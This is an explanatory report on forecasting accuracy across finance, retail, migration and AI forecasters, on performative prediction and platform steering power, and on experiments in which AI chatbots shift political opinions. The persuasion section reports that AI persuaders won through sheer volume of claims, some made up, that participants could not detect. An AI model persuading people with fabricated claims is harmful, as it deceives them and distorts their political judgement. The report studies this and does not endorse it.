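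Market forecasts have limited accuracy largely because thousands of well-funded competitors are trying to act on the same information, so the price has usually moved before a new forecast is ready. News also explains little of the movement in prices. Even when Dehkordi and colleagues gave the models all of the same day's news, it accounted for less than 1% of the variation in a stock's own daily movements. General improvements in AI may not help much either. *LiveTradeBench* (2025), which had language models manage portfolios using live prices, found that scores on ordinary AI tests poorly predicted how well the models traded.

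### Consumer spending

Shoppers have regular habits and, unlike traders, do not try to outguess the people forecasting their behaviour. Supermarkets are busier at weekends and sell more turkeys before Christmas. The 2020 M5 competition tested how well forecasters could use such habits to predict sales. Some 5,500 teams received more than five years of daily sales figures for 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores in California, Texas and Wisconsin, along with prices and a calendar of events. They predicted sales for the next 28 days. The organisers, Spyros Makridakis, Evangelos Spiliotis and Vassilios Assimakopoulos, reported the results in *M5 accuracy competition* (2022).

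They measured accuracy with a scaled error:

scaled error = √(average squared forecast error / average squared change from one day to the next in past sales)

An error of 1 means the forecasts were off by about as much as sales normally change from one day to the next. The baseline in the table is exponential smoothing, which averages past sales and gives recent days more weight. It was the most accurate of the standard methods the organisers ran for comparison, and only 7.5% of teams beat it.

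| What the teams predicted | Winner's error | Baseline's error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales of all ten stores | 0.20 | 0.43 | 53% |
| All sales in one state | 0.31 | 0.51 | 40% |
| All sales in one store | 0.40 | 0.58 | 31% |
| One department in one store | 0.57 | 0.73 | 21% |
| One product in one store | 0.88 | 0.92 | 3% |

The winner, a South Korean student, combined several models, each made of many small decision trees. The combined model had less than half the baseline's error for the ten stores together, but was hardly more accurate than the baseline for a single product in a single store.

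Chance explains much of the decline. If customers decide independently and a product sells m units a day on average, daily sales typically vary around that average by √m units. The unavoidable error as a share of average sales is therefore

√m / m = 1/√m

Even a forecaster who knows the true average exactly will make errors, because daily sales vary by chance. The typical error from chance is 1% for a store that sells 10,000 items a day, 10% for a product that sells 100 a day, and 100% for a product that sells one a day. The shop will sell none of that last product on 37% of days. Most products in a large store sell slowly, so better software can't do much to reduce this part of the error.

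Some of the difference between the rows comes from how the organisers measured errors. Total sales rise and fall with the day of the week, so the changes from one day to the next are large and easy to predict. A model that learns the weekly pattern will therefore get a low scaled error for the total. This effect doesn't explain the last column, because the organisers applied the same scale to the winner and the baseline.

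Since 2020, forecasters have begun to use models that learn from many unrelated time series and then predict a new one without further training. *Chronos* (Ansari, Stella and colleagues, 2024) found that Amazon's model of this kind was about as accurate on unfamiliar data, including the M5 sales, as models trained on that data. The original version used only the past values of a series. Its successor, described in *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025), can also use information such as planned prices and promotions, and its advantage over other models was largest where such information was available. Small shops with little data of their own have the most to gain from these models, although the models can't predict chance variation in who comes in on a given day.

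Adding up sales also does not protect a forecaster from a shock that affects everyone. The M5 competition took place in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when shoppers were emptying some shelves and ignoring others, but its entrants had to predict sales for four weeks in 2016. Their accuracy in those ordinary weeks is weak evidence of how they would have done in March 2020.

Governments and central banks usually want to know what a whole country is spending now, but official figures appear weeks later. Search data can help fill the gap. In *Predicting the Present with Google Trends* (2012), the Google economists Hyunyoung Choi and Hal Varian estimated American sales of vehicles and parts for the current month. A model that used only past sales had an average error of 6.3%. Adding the number of car-related searches reduced the average error to 5.7%. The improvement was about twice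 as large in the recession of 2007 to 2009, when past sales were a poorer guide.

Search habits can change for reasons unrelated to what a forecaster is measuring. Google Flu Trends, which estimated doctor visits from searches about flu, became the standard cautionary example. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reported that the estimates had been too high in 100 of 108 weeks. News coverage can make healthy people search for symptoms, and Google had also changed its search engine in ways that encouraged such searches.

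Payment records measure consumption more directly than signs of curiosity do, because they show purchases. *From Transactions Data to Economic Statistics* (2019), by Aladangady, Aron-Dine and colleagues, describes how economists at the US Federal Reserve used a payment company's records to estimate daily spending in each state within a few days. The economists could track spending as it fell and recovered around two hurricanes in 2017. They had to correct for shops that joined or left the payment company, which would otherwise have looked like changes in spending. The records also leave out people who pay in cash.

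Estimates like these describe the present, so unlike forecasts, they don't have to anticipate a shock. In 2020, Raj Chetty, John Friedman and colleagues used card data to show that high-income Americans had cut their spending sharply in March, long before official statistics could have revealed the pattern.

### Migration

People who apply for asylum often flee with little warning, and a government's decision on one border can redirect thousands of them. In 2015 and 2016 the numbers reaching Europe took most governments by surprise. The EU's asylum agency, then called the European Asylum Support Office and now the European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA), responded by developing an early-warning system. Carammia, Iacus and Wilkin (2022), in *Forecasting asylum-related migration flows with machine learning and data at scale*, explain how it works for each pair of countries, such as Syria and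 Germany:

1. It counts events in the country people are leaving. A public database called GDELT records events from news reports around the world in 100 languages. The researchers selected 240 types of event that might affect migration and gave each a weight, positive if it was likely to make people leave and negative if it was likely to keep them there. The system adds these up each week to produce five indexes, for politics, social unrest, conflict, the economy and government.
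2. It measures how often people in that country search Google for 17 topics, such as passports, the right of asylum, or Germany.
3. It adds the number of illegal border crossings that EU countries detect on each main route, and the share of asylum applications that each country accepts.
4. It looks for sudden changes in all these series. For example, it issues an alert when the average of the past six weeks is more than 10% above the average of the past 24. It also works out the delay after which each series best matches the number of applications.
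5. It fits a statistical model to the past 12 months, keeping the most useful clues and dropping the rest, and predicts applications for each of the next four weeks. It repeats this every week, so the clues can change.

Carammia and colleagues tested the system by simulating weekly forecasts from April 2017 to September 2019, using only data from before each forecast date. For Syrians applying for asylum in Germany, the four-week forecasts were off by 7% on average, compared with 15.2% for a baseline that used only past application numbers. The system also beat the baseline for nearly all of the 70 pairs of origin and destination countries.

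Some of the system's advantage came from being compared with a baseline that could not represent a yearly cycle. For the four weeks after 30 December 2018, for example, the system predicted that Afghans would make 3,445 asylum applications in Europe, and the baseline predicted 2,826. They made 3,424. Applications had dropped over Christmas, when some asylum offices close, and then recovered. A forecast that copied the pattern of the previous January would have been a harder test. The holiday dip also shows that the system predicts how many applications officials register, which can differ from how many people arrive.

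The errors of a model and a baseline both tend to grow over longer periods, but the model can remain more accurate. *Forecasting bilateral asylum seeker flows with high-dimensional data and machine learning techniques* (Boss, Groeger and colleagues, 2024) predicted monthly asylum applications in the EU by people from 157 countries. Three to twelve months ahead, its combination of two machine learning methods was more accurate than assuming no change. For the largest flows, forecasts using only Google search data also beat that baseline.

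The asylum agency's system is least accurate when a government changes the rules. In March 2016 the EU and Turkey agreed to stop irregular migration from Turkey. EU countries detected about 26,700 Afghans a month crossing the border illegally in the year before the agreement, and 1,430 a month in the year after. Total asylum applications roughly halved, but the fall became visible only about six months later. Most of the system's unusually large errors came early in the test, when the 12 months of data behind each forecast still reflected these changes. Carammia and colleagues found that the system usually adapted to a change after a short delay, and occasionally predicted one.

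The best predictors of Syrian asylum applications in Germany changed over time. Until the summer of 2018, they included the share of applications that Greece accepted and searches in Syria about Egypt. After that, searches about Greece, Germany and passports mattered more, as did events in Turkey. Carammia and colleagues think the selected predictors reveal the causes of each flow. A predictor that stops being useful within two years may have been a cause whose importance changed, or it may have been a coincidence.

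The Danish Refugee Council, a humanitarian charity, has used a system called Foresight since early 2020 to predict how many people from a country will be living away from home because of conflict or persecution, either elsewhere in the country or abroad (Nair, Madsen and Kjærum, *An Explainable Forecasting System for Humanitarian Needs Assessment*). The charity's *Global Displacement Forecast 2026* (2026) used 148 indicators from 18 public sources to make forecasts one to three years ahead.

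HDX's *Future Displacement Forecasts*, a page on a UN data-sharing site, reports that Foresight's first 188 forecasts were wrong by an average of 19%. Half of the errors were below 10%, so the other half must have averaged more than 28%. About 60% of the forecasts were too low, a common weakness of models that predict from similar past cases, since the worst crises have few precedents.

Foresight's average error of 19% may make it look more accurate than it is, because it predicts the total number of displaced people, most of whom were already displaced when it made the forecast. Suppose a country has 1 million displaced people and the number rises to 1.2 million. A forecast of 1.05 million would be only 12.5% too low, but it would have missed three quarters of the increase. The Migration Data Portal's *Foresight* describes the system as often more accurate than the figures that aid organisations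 use for planning. A comparison with a forecast of no change would be more informative.

New events can quickly make such a system's forecasts out of date. In April 2026, the council's latest forecast predicted that 4.2 million more people would be displaced by the end of 2027. Arab News' *Forced displacements to soar by 4.2m by 2027, aid group warns* (2026) reported that the figure left out people fleeing the war in the Middle East because its data ended in 2025. The predicted increase was less than 4% of the 117.3 million people already displaced, so even a forecast of no change could look accurate for the world as a whole.

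A government can use the same forecast to help people or to keep them out. If a model predicts that 5,000 people will reach an island next month, officials can send doctors or patrol boats. EUAA's *An innovative framework analysing asylum related migration* (2023) says the purpose is to have staff and money ready before applications rise, so that countries can process each one quickly and properly. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York (2026), which is funding it, the Danish Refugee Council is extending a scheme to Nigeria and Colombia that identifies likely displacement three to four months ahead and triggers help the partners agreed in advance. But Patouna's *‘Getting Ready’*, a study of forecasts for Greece, lists border management as a use alongside reception centres and humanitarian aid. The Living Library noted that Frontex, the EU's border agency, was expanding its forecasts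 of irregular crossings while the asylum agency was developing its own. If officials close a route, the forecast will turn out wrong, and the people it counted may be stuck somewhere that no European agency is monitoring.

### AI systems as general forecasters

The models above each do one job. Language models can also answer almost any question about the future, from next month's inflation rate to the chance of a ceasefire, by searching for information and estimating a probability. ForecastBench, a continuous test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting competitions. It uses the Brier score, which is the average of

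(predicted probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 70% chance to an event that happens scores 0.09, while always answering 50% scores 0.25.

AI systems now score about as well as superforecasters on this test. The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had put the best language models 0.017 points behind, a gap equal to about a year of progress. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had scores statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. These systems did best on questions drawn from statistics such as economic series, share prices and counts of violent incidents. Cassi's system also ranked above the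 typical superforecaster on questions taken from prediction markets, which more often concern unusual events.

Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters on ForecastBench last made predictions in 2024, so AI systems are being compared with an old result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute behind ForecastBench acknowledges the same limitation and planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026. The forecasting site Metaculus has compared AI systems with professionals answering the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals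 still finished above every AI system.

Prediction market prices are as hard to beat as stock market prices. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price along with each question, so they can copy it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters that had entered by August had done worse than the price. Once Dominus allowed for the number of forecasters tested, none had reliably done better, including the superforecasters.

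Anyone who wants to steer a population needs conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if someone takes a certain action. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists these among the main open questions now that AI can match the best human forecasters on ordinary forecasts. Conditional forecasts are harder to test because nobody can check a prediction about a policy that the government never adopts. Even a correct conditional forecast may not identify a cause. For example, share prices might usually fall after a certain party wins, but only because that party tends to win when the economy is weak.

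### Accuracy by domain

The rows of this table use different measures, so each model is best compared with the baseline in its own row. The row for the 2026 Senate elections repeats Verasight's result for simulated voters.

| What forecasters predicted | Horizon | Unit | Model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US share returns, 1987–2016 | 1 month | One stock | R² of 0.40% | No return above the safe rate: R² of 0 |
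| US stock market return | 1 month | Whole market | Squared error 3.45% lower than baseline | Historical average |
| US stock market return | 6 months | Whole market | Squared error 15.12% lower than baseline | Historical average |
| US share prices after the market opens, 2026 | Same day | One stock | Rank correlation between −0.02 and 0.01 | Random ranking: 0 |
| Walmart sales | 1–28 days | Ten stores | Scaled error of 0.20 | Exponential smoothing: 0.43 |
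| Walmart sales | 1–28 days | One store | Scaled error of 0.40 | Exponential smoothing: 0.58 |
| Walmart sales | 1–28 days | One product in one store | Scaled error of 0.88 | Exponential smoothing: 0.92 |
| US sales of vehicles and parts | Current month | Whole country | Average error of 5.7% | Past sales only: 6.3% |
| Asylum applications by Syrians in Germany | 4 weeks | One nationality in one country | Average error of 7% | Past applications only: 15.2% |
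| Asylum applications in the EU | 3–12 months | One nationality | Lower error than baseline | No change |
| Displaced people | 1–3 years | One country | Average error of 19% | Aid organisations' planning figures: often less accurate |
| 2026 US Senate elections | 5 weeks | One state | Error of 8.3 points in the margin | Polling averages: 6.4 points |
| ForecastBench questions | Varies | One event or statistic | Best AI systems level with baseline | Superforecasters in 2024 |

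## When a forecast changes what it forecasts

A published forecast can steer people's behaviour as well as predict it. Some voters who see polls and election odds may vote differently, or stay at home, because of them. The sales forecasts in the M5 competition could not affect what Walmart's customers bought, because the customers never saw them. But a prediction that nobody outside an organisation sees can also steer people if the organisation acts on it, as a video platform does when it promotes what it expects people to watch.

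### Public forecasts that come true

Morgenstern thought that people's reactions would make any widely believed forecast wrong. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, writing about prices, and Simon, writing about elections, proved that at least one forecast can still come true after people react to it. Their proofs assume that the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

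Let ŷ be the published forecast of a candidate's vote share, and R(ŷ) the share the candidate gets after voters have seen it. Both lie between 0 and 1. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the proof with a diagram, which amounts to three steps:

1. If the forecast is 0, the result cannot be lower than the forecast, so R(0) − 0 is zero or more.
2. If the forecast is 1, the result cannot be higher than the forecast, so R(1) − 1 is zero or less.
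3. As ŷ rises from 0 to 1, the difference R(ŷ) − ŷ changes continuously, so it must equal zero somewhere on the way. At that point the result equals the forecast.

If the outcome does jump, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose a candidate's supporters become complacent if the published forecast is 50% or more, and the candidate then gets 48%. If the forecast is below 50%, they all turn out and the candidate gets 52%, so every possible forecast is wrong. A jump like this is unlikely in a large electorate, because different voters would become complacent at different points.

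The theorem shows that a correct forecast exists, but a forecaster needs to know how people will react in order to find it. Suppose that voters like to back a winner, and that

y = 0.38 + 0.2ŷ

where y is the candidate's actual share. Each extra point in the forecast then brings the candidate 0.2 points. The forecast that comes true is 0.38 / 0.8 = 47.5%.

| Published forecast | Result | Error in the forecast (points) |
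|---|---|---|
| 40% | 46% | 6 too low |
| 47.5% | 47.5% | 0 |
| 55% | 49% | 6 too high |
| 60% | 50% | 10 too high |

A forecaster who wants the candidate to do well can publish a false forecast of 55% and gain the candidate 1.5 points. But that is only a fifth of the exaggeration, and the count will then show that the forecast was six points too high, so voters may not believe the next one.

The lie also works less well if voters have other forecasts to consult. If they go by the average of five forecasts and the other four are 47.5%, a single forecast of 55% raises the average to 49% and the candidate's share to 47.8%, a gain of 0.3 points instead of 1.5. The philosopher Philippe van Basshuysen argues that a forecast's influence depends on how many people it reaches, whether they accept it and how relevant it is to them. In *Performative Power in Science* (van Basshuysen, 2025), he worries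 more about one forecaster, or a group with uniform views, gaining more influence than the quality of its work justifies than about forecasts changing behaviour. Consulting ten chatbots would therefore be a poor safeguard if their forecasts were all based on the same polls.

A forecaster may even be able to steer people without lying, because more than one forecast may come true, depending on which one is published. If a trusted analyst predicts that a bank will fail, its customers may rush to withdraw their money and cause it to fail, whereas they may leave their money there and keep the bank alive if the analyst predicts that it will survive.

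### Models that change their own data

In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought this idea into machine learning and called it performative prediction. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon had considered a single public forecast of a total. A machine learning model makes a separate prediction about each person, and these predictions can change the total even if nobody sees them.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two examples from hospitals. If a model predicts that a patient is likely to die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, which helps make the prediction come true. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, staff may arrange extra care that prevents the return, so the prediction turns out to be wrong. A hospital that judged the models only by their accuracy might keep the harmful one and discard the useful one.

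Perdomo and colleagues describe such effects with a distribution map, D(θ), where θ is the set of numbers that define a model and D(θ) is the data that people generate once that model is in use. In performative prediction this data depends on θ, unlike in ordinary machine learning, where it is the same whatever the model.

Suppose that a platform estimates the chance that viewers will watch a certain kind of video. The higher the estimate, θ, the more prominently it displays these videos, so that the share of viewers who watch is

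0.1 + 0.7θ

The platform measures its error with the Brier score, the average squared error of its estimates.

| Estimate (θ) | Share who watch | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

An estimate of one third is performatively stable, meaning that no other estimate better fits the data it produces. The platform predicts that a third of viewers will watch, and a third of them do, so it has no reason to change its estimate. An estimate of zero is performatively optimal, meaning that it has the smallest error when each estimate is tested on the data it produces. With this estimate, the platform hides the videos, and 90% of viewers behave as predicted. It is a less accurate description of what people would otherwise do, but it makes them more predictable.

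Most platforms regularly retrain their models on new data. If this platform starts with an estimate of 50%, 45% of viewers watch, so it changes its estimate to 45%. Then 41.5% watch, and so on until the estimate settles at one third. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles at a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

In this condition, ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards as the model moves away from the best one, and β measures how much the slope of the error changes when the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error in this example, β/γ is 1 and ε is 0.7, so each round removes 30% of the distance. If raising the estimate by 10 points instead lowered viewing by 12, each retraining would overshoot by more than the last.

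Retraining will not lead the platform to the optimal estimate of zero. To see why, let φ be the model now in use and θ a possible replacement, and let Risk(θ, D(φ)) be the error that θ would have on today's data. The error of the replacement once it is in use is

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The platform can reduce the first term by learning from the data it already has. The bracketed term is the effect of steering, the change in error when people respond to the new model. If the platform replaces one third with zero, the first term is 0.33, worse than the present 0.22. But steering then reduces the error by 0.23, to 0.10. A platform that looks only at existing data would reject the change because it would see only the 0.33.

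*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that a firm can check whether a model is stable using only the data that the model produces. To check whether it is optimal, the firm would need to know how every alternative would perform in use. The firm can learn about alternatives by trying them on some of its users, which is why randomised trials are so useful for steering.

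A firm can sometimes work out the effect of its predictions from past data, without running a trial. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) studied when this is possible in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. If the model always gave similar people similar predictions, the firm generally can't tell whether the prediction or the people's own characteristics caused the outcome. It has a better chance if it recorded its predictions and they either varied partly at random or fell into a few categories, so that nearly identical people on either side of a cut-off received different predictions.

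### A definition of the power to steer

*Performative Power* turns the ability to steer into a number, defined as

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

where the sum Σ runs over every person u in U, and

- U is the group of people, and |U| is how many there are.
- F is the set of changes the firm could make, and f is one of them.
- z(u) is what person u does now, and z_f(u) is what they would do if the firm made change f.
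- dist is the size of the difference between the two. For votes, it could be 1 if the person's vote changes and 0 if it doesn't.
- E takes the average over chance, since people do not always act the same way.
- sup (short for supremum) picks out the largest value that any change in F can reach or approach.

In the bandwagon example, suppose voters would believe any forecast between 40% and 55%, and everyone who reacts to a forecast moves in the same direction. The forecaster can then move at most 1.5% of voters compared with publishing the correct 47.5%, so P is 0.015. P depends on F, so if voters would believe a forecast of 100%, the same formula would give a P of 0.105.

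Nobody can change a candidate's share of these voters by more than P, because the share cannot change by more than the proportion of people who change their vote. A researcher can learn something about P without testing every possible change, because P is at least as large as the measured effect of any one change.

The paper proves three main results about performative power. The first is that a firm gains little from steering if P is small:

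error from learning alone − lowest possible error ≤ 4 × L × P

The proof assumes that L, the most the error can change when a person's data change by one unit, is finite. When P is large, the bound may be of little use. For the video platform, it allows a gain of almost 1.9, which is more than the largest possible squared error. The actual gain is 0.12.

The second result is that a firm has more power when it can treat each person differently. This assumes that people know the firm's rule and will change their behaviour to satisfy it as long as the effort doesn't outweigh the benefit. Suppose a platform promotes only videos of at least a certain length, and three people normally make videos of 6, 8 and 10 minutes. Each would add up to four minutes to be promoted. With a single minimum of 10 minutes, they add four, two and zero minutes, an average of two. No other single minimum raises the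 average further. If the platform can set a separate minimum for each person, all three add four minutes, so its power doubles.

The third result is that competition reduces power, because people will put up with less before they leave if a rival service is nearly as good. In the paper's model, two firms are enough to reduce each other's power to zero. This assumes that their services are perfect substitutes, people always choose the firm that offers them more, and each firm applies a single cut-off that would not lose it money. Firms that collude can regain the power of a monopoly.

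Real platforms are rarely perfect substitutes, since someone who leaves a social network also leaves behind friends or an audience. And competition works in this model because people understand what each firm demands of them. Voters who don't know that a platform favours one candidate have no reason to switch platforms.

### How far a search engine can redirect clicks

The first estimate of performative power came from old data on search advertising. *Performative Power* used a study by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam, which found that an advertisement in the top position received 0.0048 more clicks per display than it would have in the second. That is about 21% more clicks, but just one extra click for roughly every 200 displays.

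*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) then measured the effect directly for ordinary search results. The aim was to find out how much Google could redirect web traffic, a central question in the European Commission's case against the company for favouring its own shopping service, which led to a €2.42 billion fine in 2017.

The researchers did not need Google's cooperation because they wrote a browser extension that rearranged the page in about 40 milliseconds, before the user could see it. 85 people installed it. For each search, the extension randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. It recorded which result the person clicked but not what they had searched for. Between September 2023 and January 2024, it collected about 57,000 clicks, nearly all of them on Google.

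Google's top result normally received 43% of clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, it received 24%. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points, more than half of its usual clicks. In an early round of testing, users showed no sign of noticing the changes.

Whichever result came first received the most clicks. But the result Google had ranked first got more clicks in that position than the other results did, so Google's ranking partly reflected what people wanted and partly influenced what they chose.

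The effect was larger when Google also displayed advertisements and shopping boxes. On searches where a shopping box normally appeared, the top result lost 66% of its clicks if it moved down one place and appeared alongside ads and a shopping box. These searches were only 3.2% of the total.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used this result in a thought experiment about a shopping site. Suppose that 80% of the site's referrals come from Google, and that in 70% of those cases it is one of the top two results. They assumed that the loss would be a fifth smaller for the second result than for the first, and cautiously applied the smaller figure to both. Google could then redirect

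0.8 × 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.66) ≈ 30%

of the site's traffic. A search engine needs both a large effect on its own users and a large share of the traffic to have this much power.

The researchers recruited the participants personally or by email, so the exact figures may not apply to everyone. The experiment is still strong evidence that a search engine can steer clicks, but much weaker evidence that it can steer votes. A person loses almost nothing by clicking the second result instead of the first, and the two pages may be equally useful. The effect of position was larger for searches with more possible results, perhaps because those results were more alike. Most voters see a bigger difference between candidates than between search results, and a browser extension can't record how they vote.

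Later work has examined political opinions but has not estimated the maximum effect a platform could have. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), by Stratis Tsirtsis and colleagues, found that AI writing tools systematically changed the direction of people's posts on contested topics.

### Whether polls and odds change votes

Election forecasts could affect both whom people vote for and whether they vote at all. Most of the experiments concern turnout. In a standard model by the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook, a person votes if

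p × B + D > C

where p is the chance that their vote decides the election, B is the benefit to them if their side wins, D is their sense of duty and C is the cost of voting. A forecast that makes the result look certain lowers p. In a national election p is tiny anyway, so the forecast should matter only if people greatly overestimate it.

Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, tested whether people judge a race differently when a forecast gives a candidate's chance of winning instead of the expected vote share. A small lead in votes can mean a large chance of winning. For example, a candidate with an expected share of 52% and a standard error of two points has about an 84% chance of winning. In a survey experiment with 4,151 Americans, those who saw the chance of winning were more certain that the leader would win than those who saw the expected vote share. About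 one in ten mistook the chance of winning for a share of the vote.

The researchers then had people play a game that simulated elections, with 1,171 participants according to the Pew Research Center. Participants voted less often as the stated odds of winning moved away from 50:50, but forecasts of the vote share had no detectable effect. People may behave differently in real elections.

The forecaster Nate Silver objected that people who saw probabilities thought the leader was less likely to win than the forecast implied. In *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020), the political scientist Matt Grossmann suggests that the findings are compatible, because people may hear that a candidate has a 75% chance, reduce it to 65%, and still expect a landslide. Silver's point therefore counts against the claim that people overestimate the leader's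 chances, but it doesn't explain why they voted less in the game.

Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations*, found a similar confusion with a real forecast. Shortly before the 2022 French presidential election, they showed some of 2,934 people a forecast by *The Economist*. People who saw only the expected vote shares lowered their estimate of Emmanuel Macron's share by almost five points, which brought it closer to the actual result. People who saw only his chance of reaching the second round raised their estimate of his share by a similar amount. When people saw both, the effects cancelled out. A forecaster could therefore move voters' expectations in either direction by choosing which accurate number to publish. The experiment did not test whether this changed how anyone voted.

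Evidence from real elections is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories where, until a reform, people voted after exit polls for the rest of the country had come out. Turnout was 12 points lower under that arrangement. An exit poll leaves much less doubt than a forecast, so this is probably close to the largest effect published numbers can have. In American field experiments, phone calls saying that a race was close raised turnout among those who answered. Postcards with the same kind of message had no effect, perhaps because many people never read them. In surveys from 1952 to 2016, Americans who expected one candidate to win comfortably were about 2.5% less likely to vote, but they may have differed from other Americans in ways the researchers could not measure.

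Even if forecasts caused that whole difference, it would rarely change who wins. If 52 out of every 100 voters support the leader, about 8% of those supporters would have to stay home to tie the race, even if all of the rival's supporters voted. In a contest decided by half a point, a much smaller loss would be enough.

Complacency has the opposite effect to the bandwagon in the invented example, so a false forecast of victory could lose a candidate votes. Some politicians seem to think it would. In *Calling Gevald*, Yechiam and Zeif (2024) describe a video that Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's prime minister, released an hour before voting ended in April 2019, warning that turnout among his opponents had reached 61%. Some studies have found that polls also influence which party people choose in multi-party elections, but Barnfield and colleagues describe the overall evidence on how polls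 affect behaviour as mixed.

Traders react more visibly to forecasts than voters do. On the night of the 2018 midterms, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial results and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. The odds of a Republican House on the betting site PredictIt rose above 50%, and Westwood and colleagues report that US government bond yields also rose briefly.

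Betting odds now reach many more people. Fortune (2026) reports that CNN uses prices from the prediction market Kalshi in a segment called "The Odds". CNBC has a similar deal, according to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025). These prices show chances of winning, the format that lowered voting in the game. Someone with enough money could also try to shift the odds viewers see by placing large bets. The odds may also affect trust in the election result. In a survey described in Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting* (2026), more than a third of likely voters said they would have less confidence in a result that differed from the market's odds.

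### What the theory leaves out

The basic theory of performative prediction assumes that people respond to a model in the same way whether it is the first they have encountered or the hundredth. But preferences, habits and trust can change slowly, and a short experiment may miss this. Suppose a platform moves its users' opinions by 0.1 points a week. If each shift lasts, opinions will have moved by about five points after a year, but if each shift fades within a week, they will stay within about 0.1 points of where they began. A one-week experiment would give the same result in both cases. Some researchers have extended the theory to account for the past, but someone still has to measure how long the effects last.

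Experiments like the one on Google also assume that what one person sees doesn't affect what another does. This is reasonable for web searches, which people mostly do alone, but less so for politics, because people discuss what they have seen. If a platform persuades one member of a family and she persuades two others, an experiment that compares individuals may underestimate the effect, or miss it if the others are in the comparison group.

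Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that the theory also doesn't fully capture what the philosopher Ian Hacking called the looping effect. When experts classify people, the people may change how they see themselves, and the experts then have to change the classification. If campaigns and journalists kept describing a group of voters as angry and left behind, some members might begin to think of themselves that way and vote accordingly. The theory can represent a change in how many people belong to a category, but not an ongoing change in what the category means.

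## How far AI and platforms have been shown to move people

When researchers pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot for 15 minutes, their answers to survey questions often change considerably. The effects on what people think months later and on whether they vote are much smaller. Several of the largest experiments on social media found no effect on political attitudes.

### Opinions after one conversation

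*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people who were skilled at persuasion and stood to win up to £1,000. In three experiments, 4,055 people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The table gives the average shift relative to the shift among people who chatted to an AI about something other than politics.

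| Persuader | Shift towards the persuader's position (points) |
|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and were paid to research them for about eight hours. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was too small to rule out chance. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

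The models' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. But a chatbot has this advantage only with people willing to read nearly 2,000 words of argument.

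Preferences between well-known candidates may be harder to change. In the 2024 experiment by David Rand and his colleagues, a chat of about six minutes moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Harris, and Harris supporters just over two points towards Trump, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Larger models tend to persuade more. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a study of nearly 77,000 people in which each tenfold increase in a model's computing power added about 1.6 points to its effect. This supports the argument that steering will become stronger as AI improves, but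 at that rate a model would need about a thousand times as much computing power to gain five points.

### What remains months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants to answer the same questions again, and 2,782 answered five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

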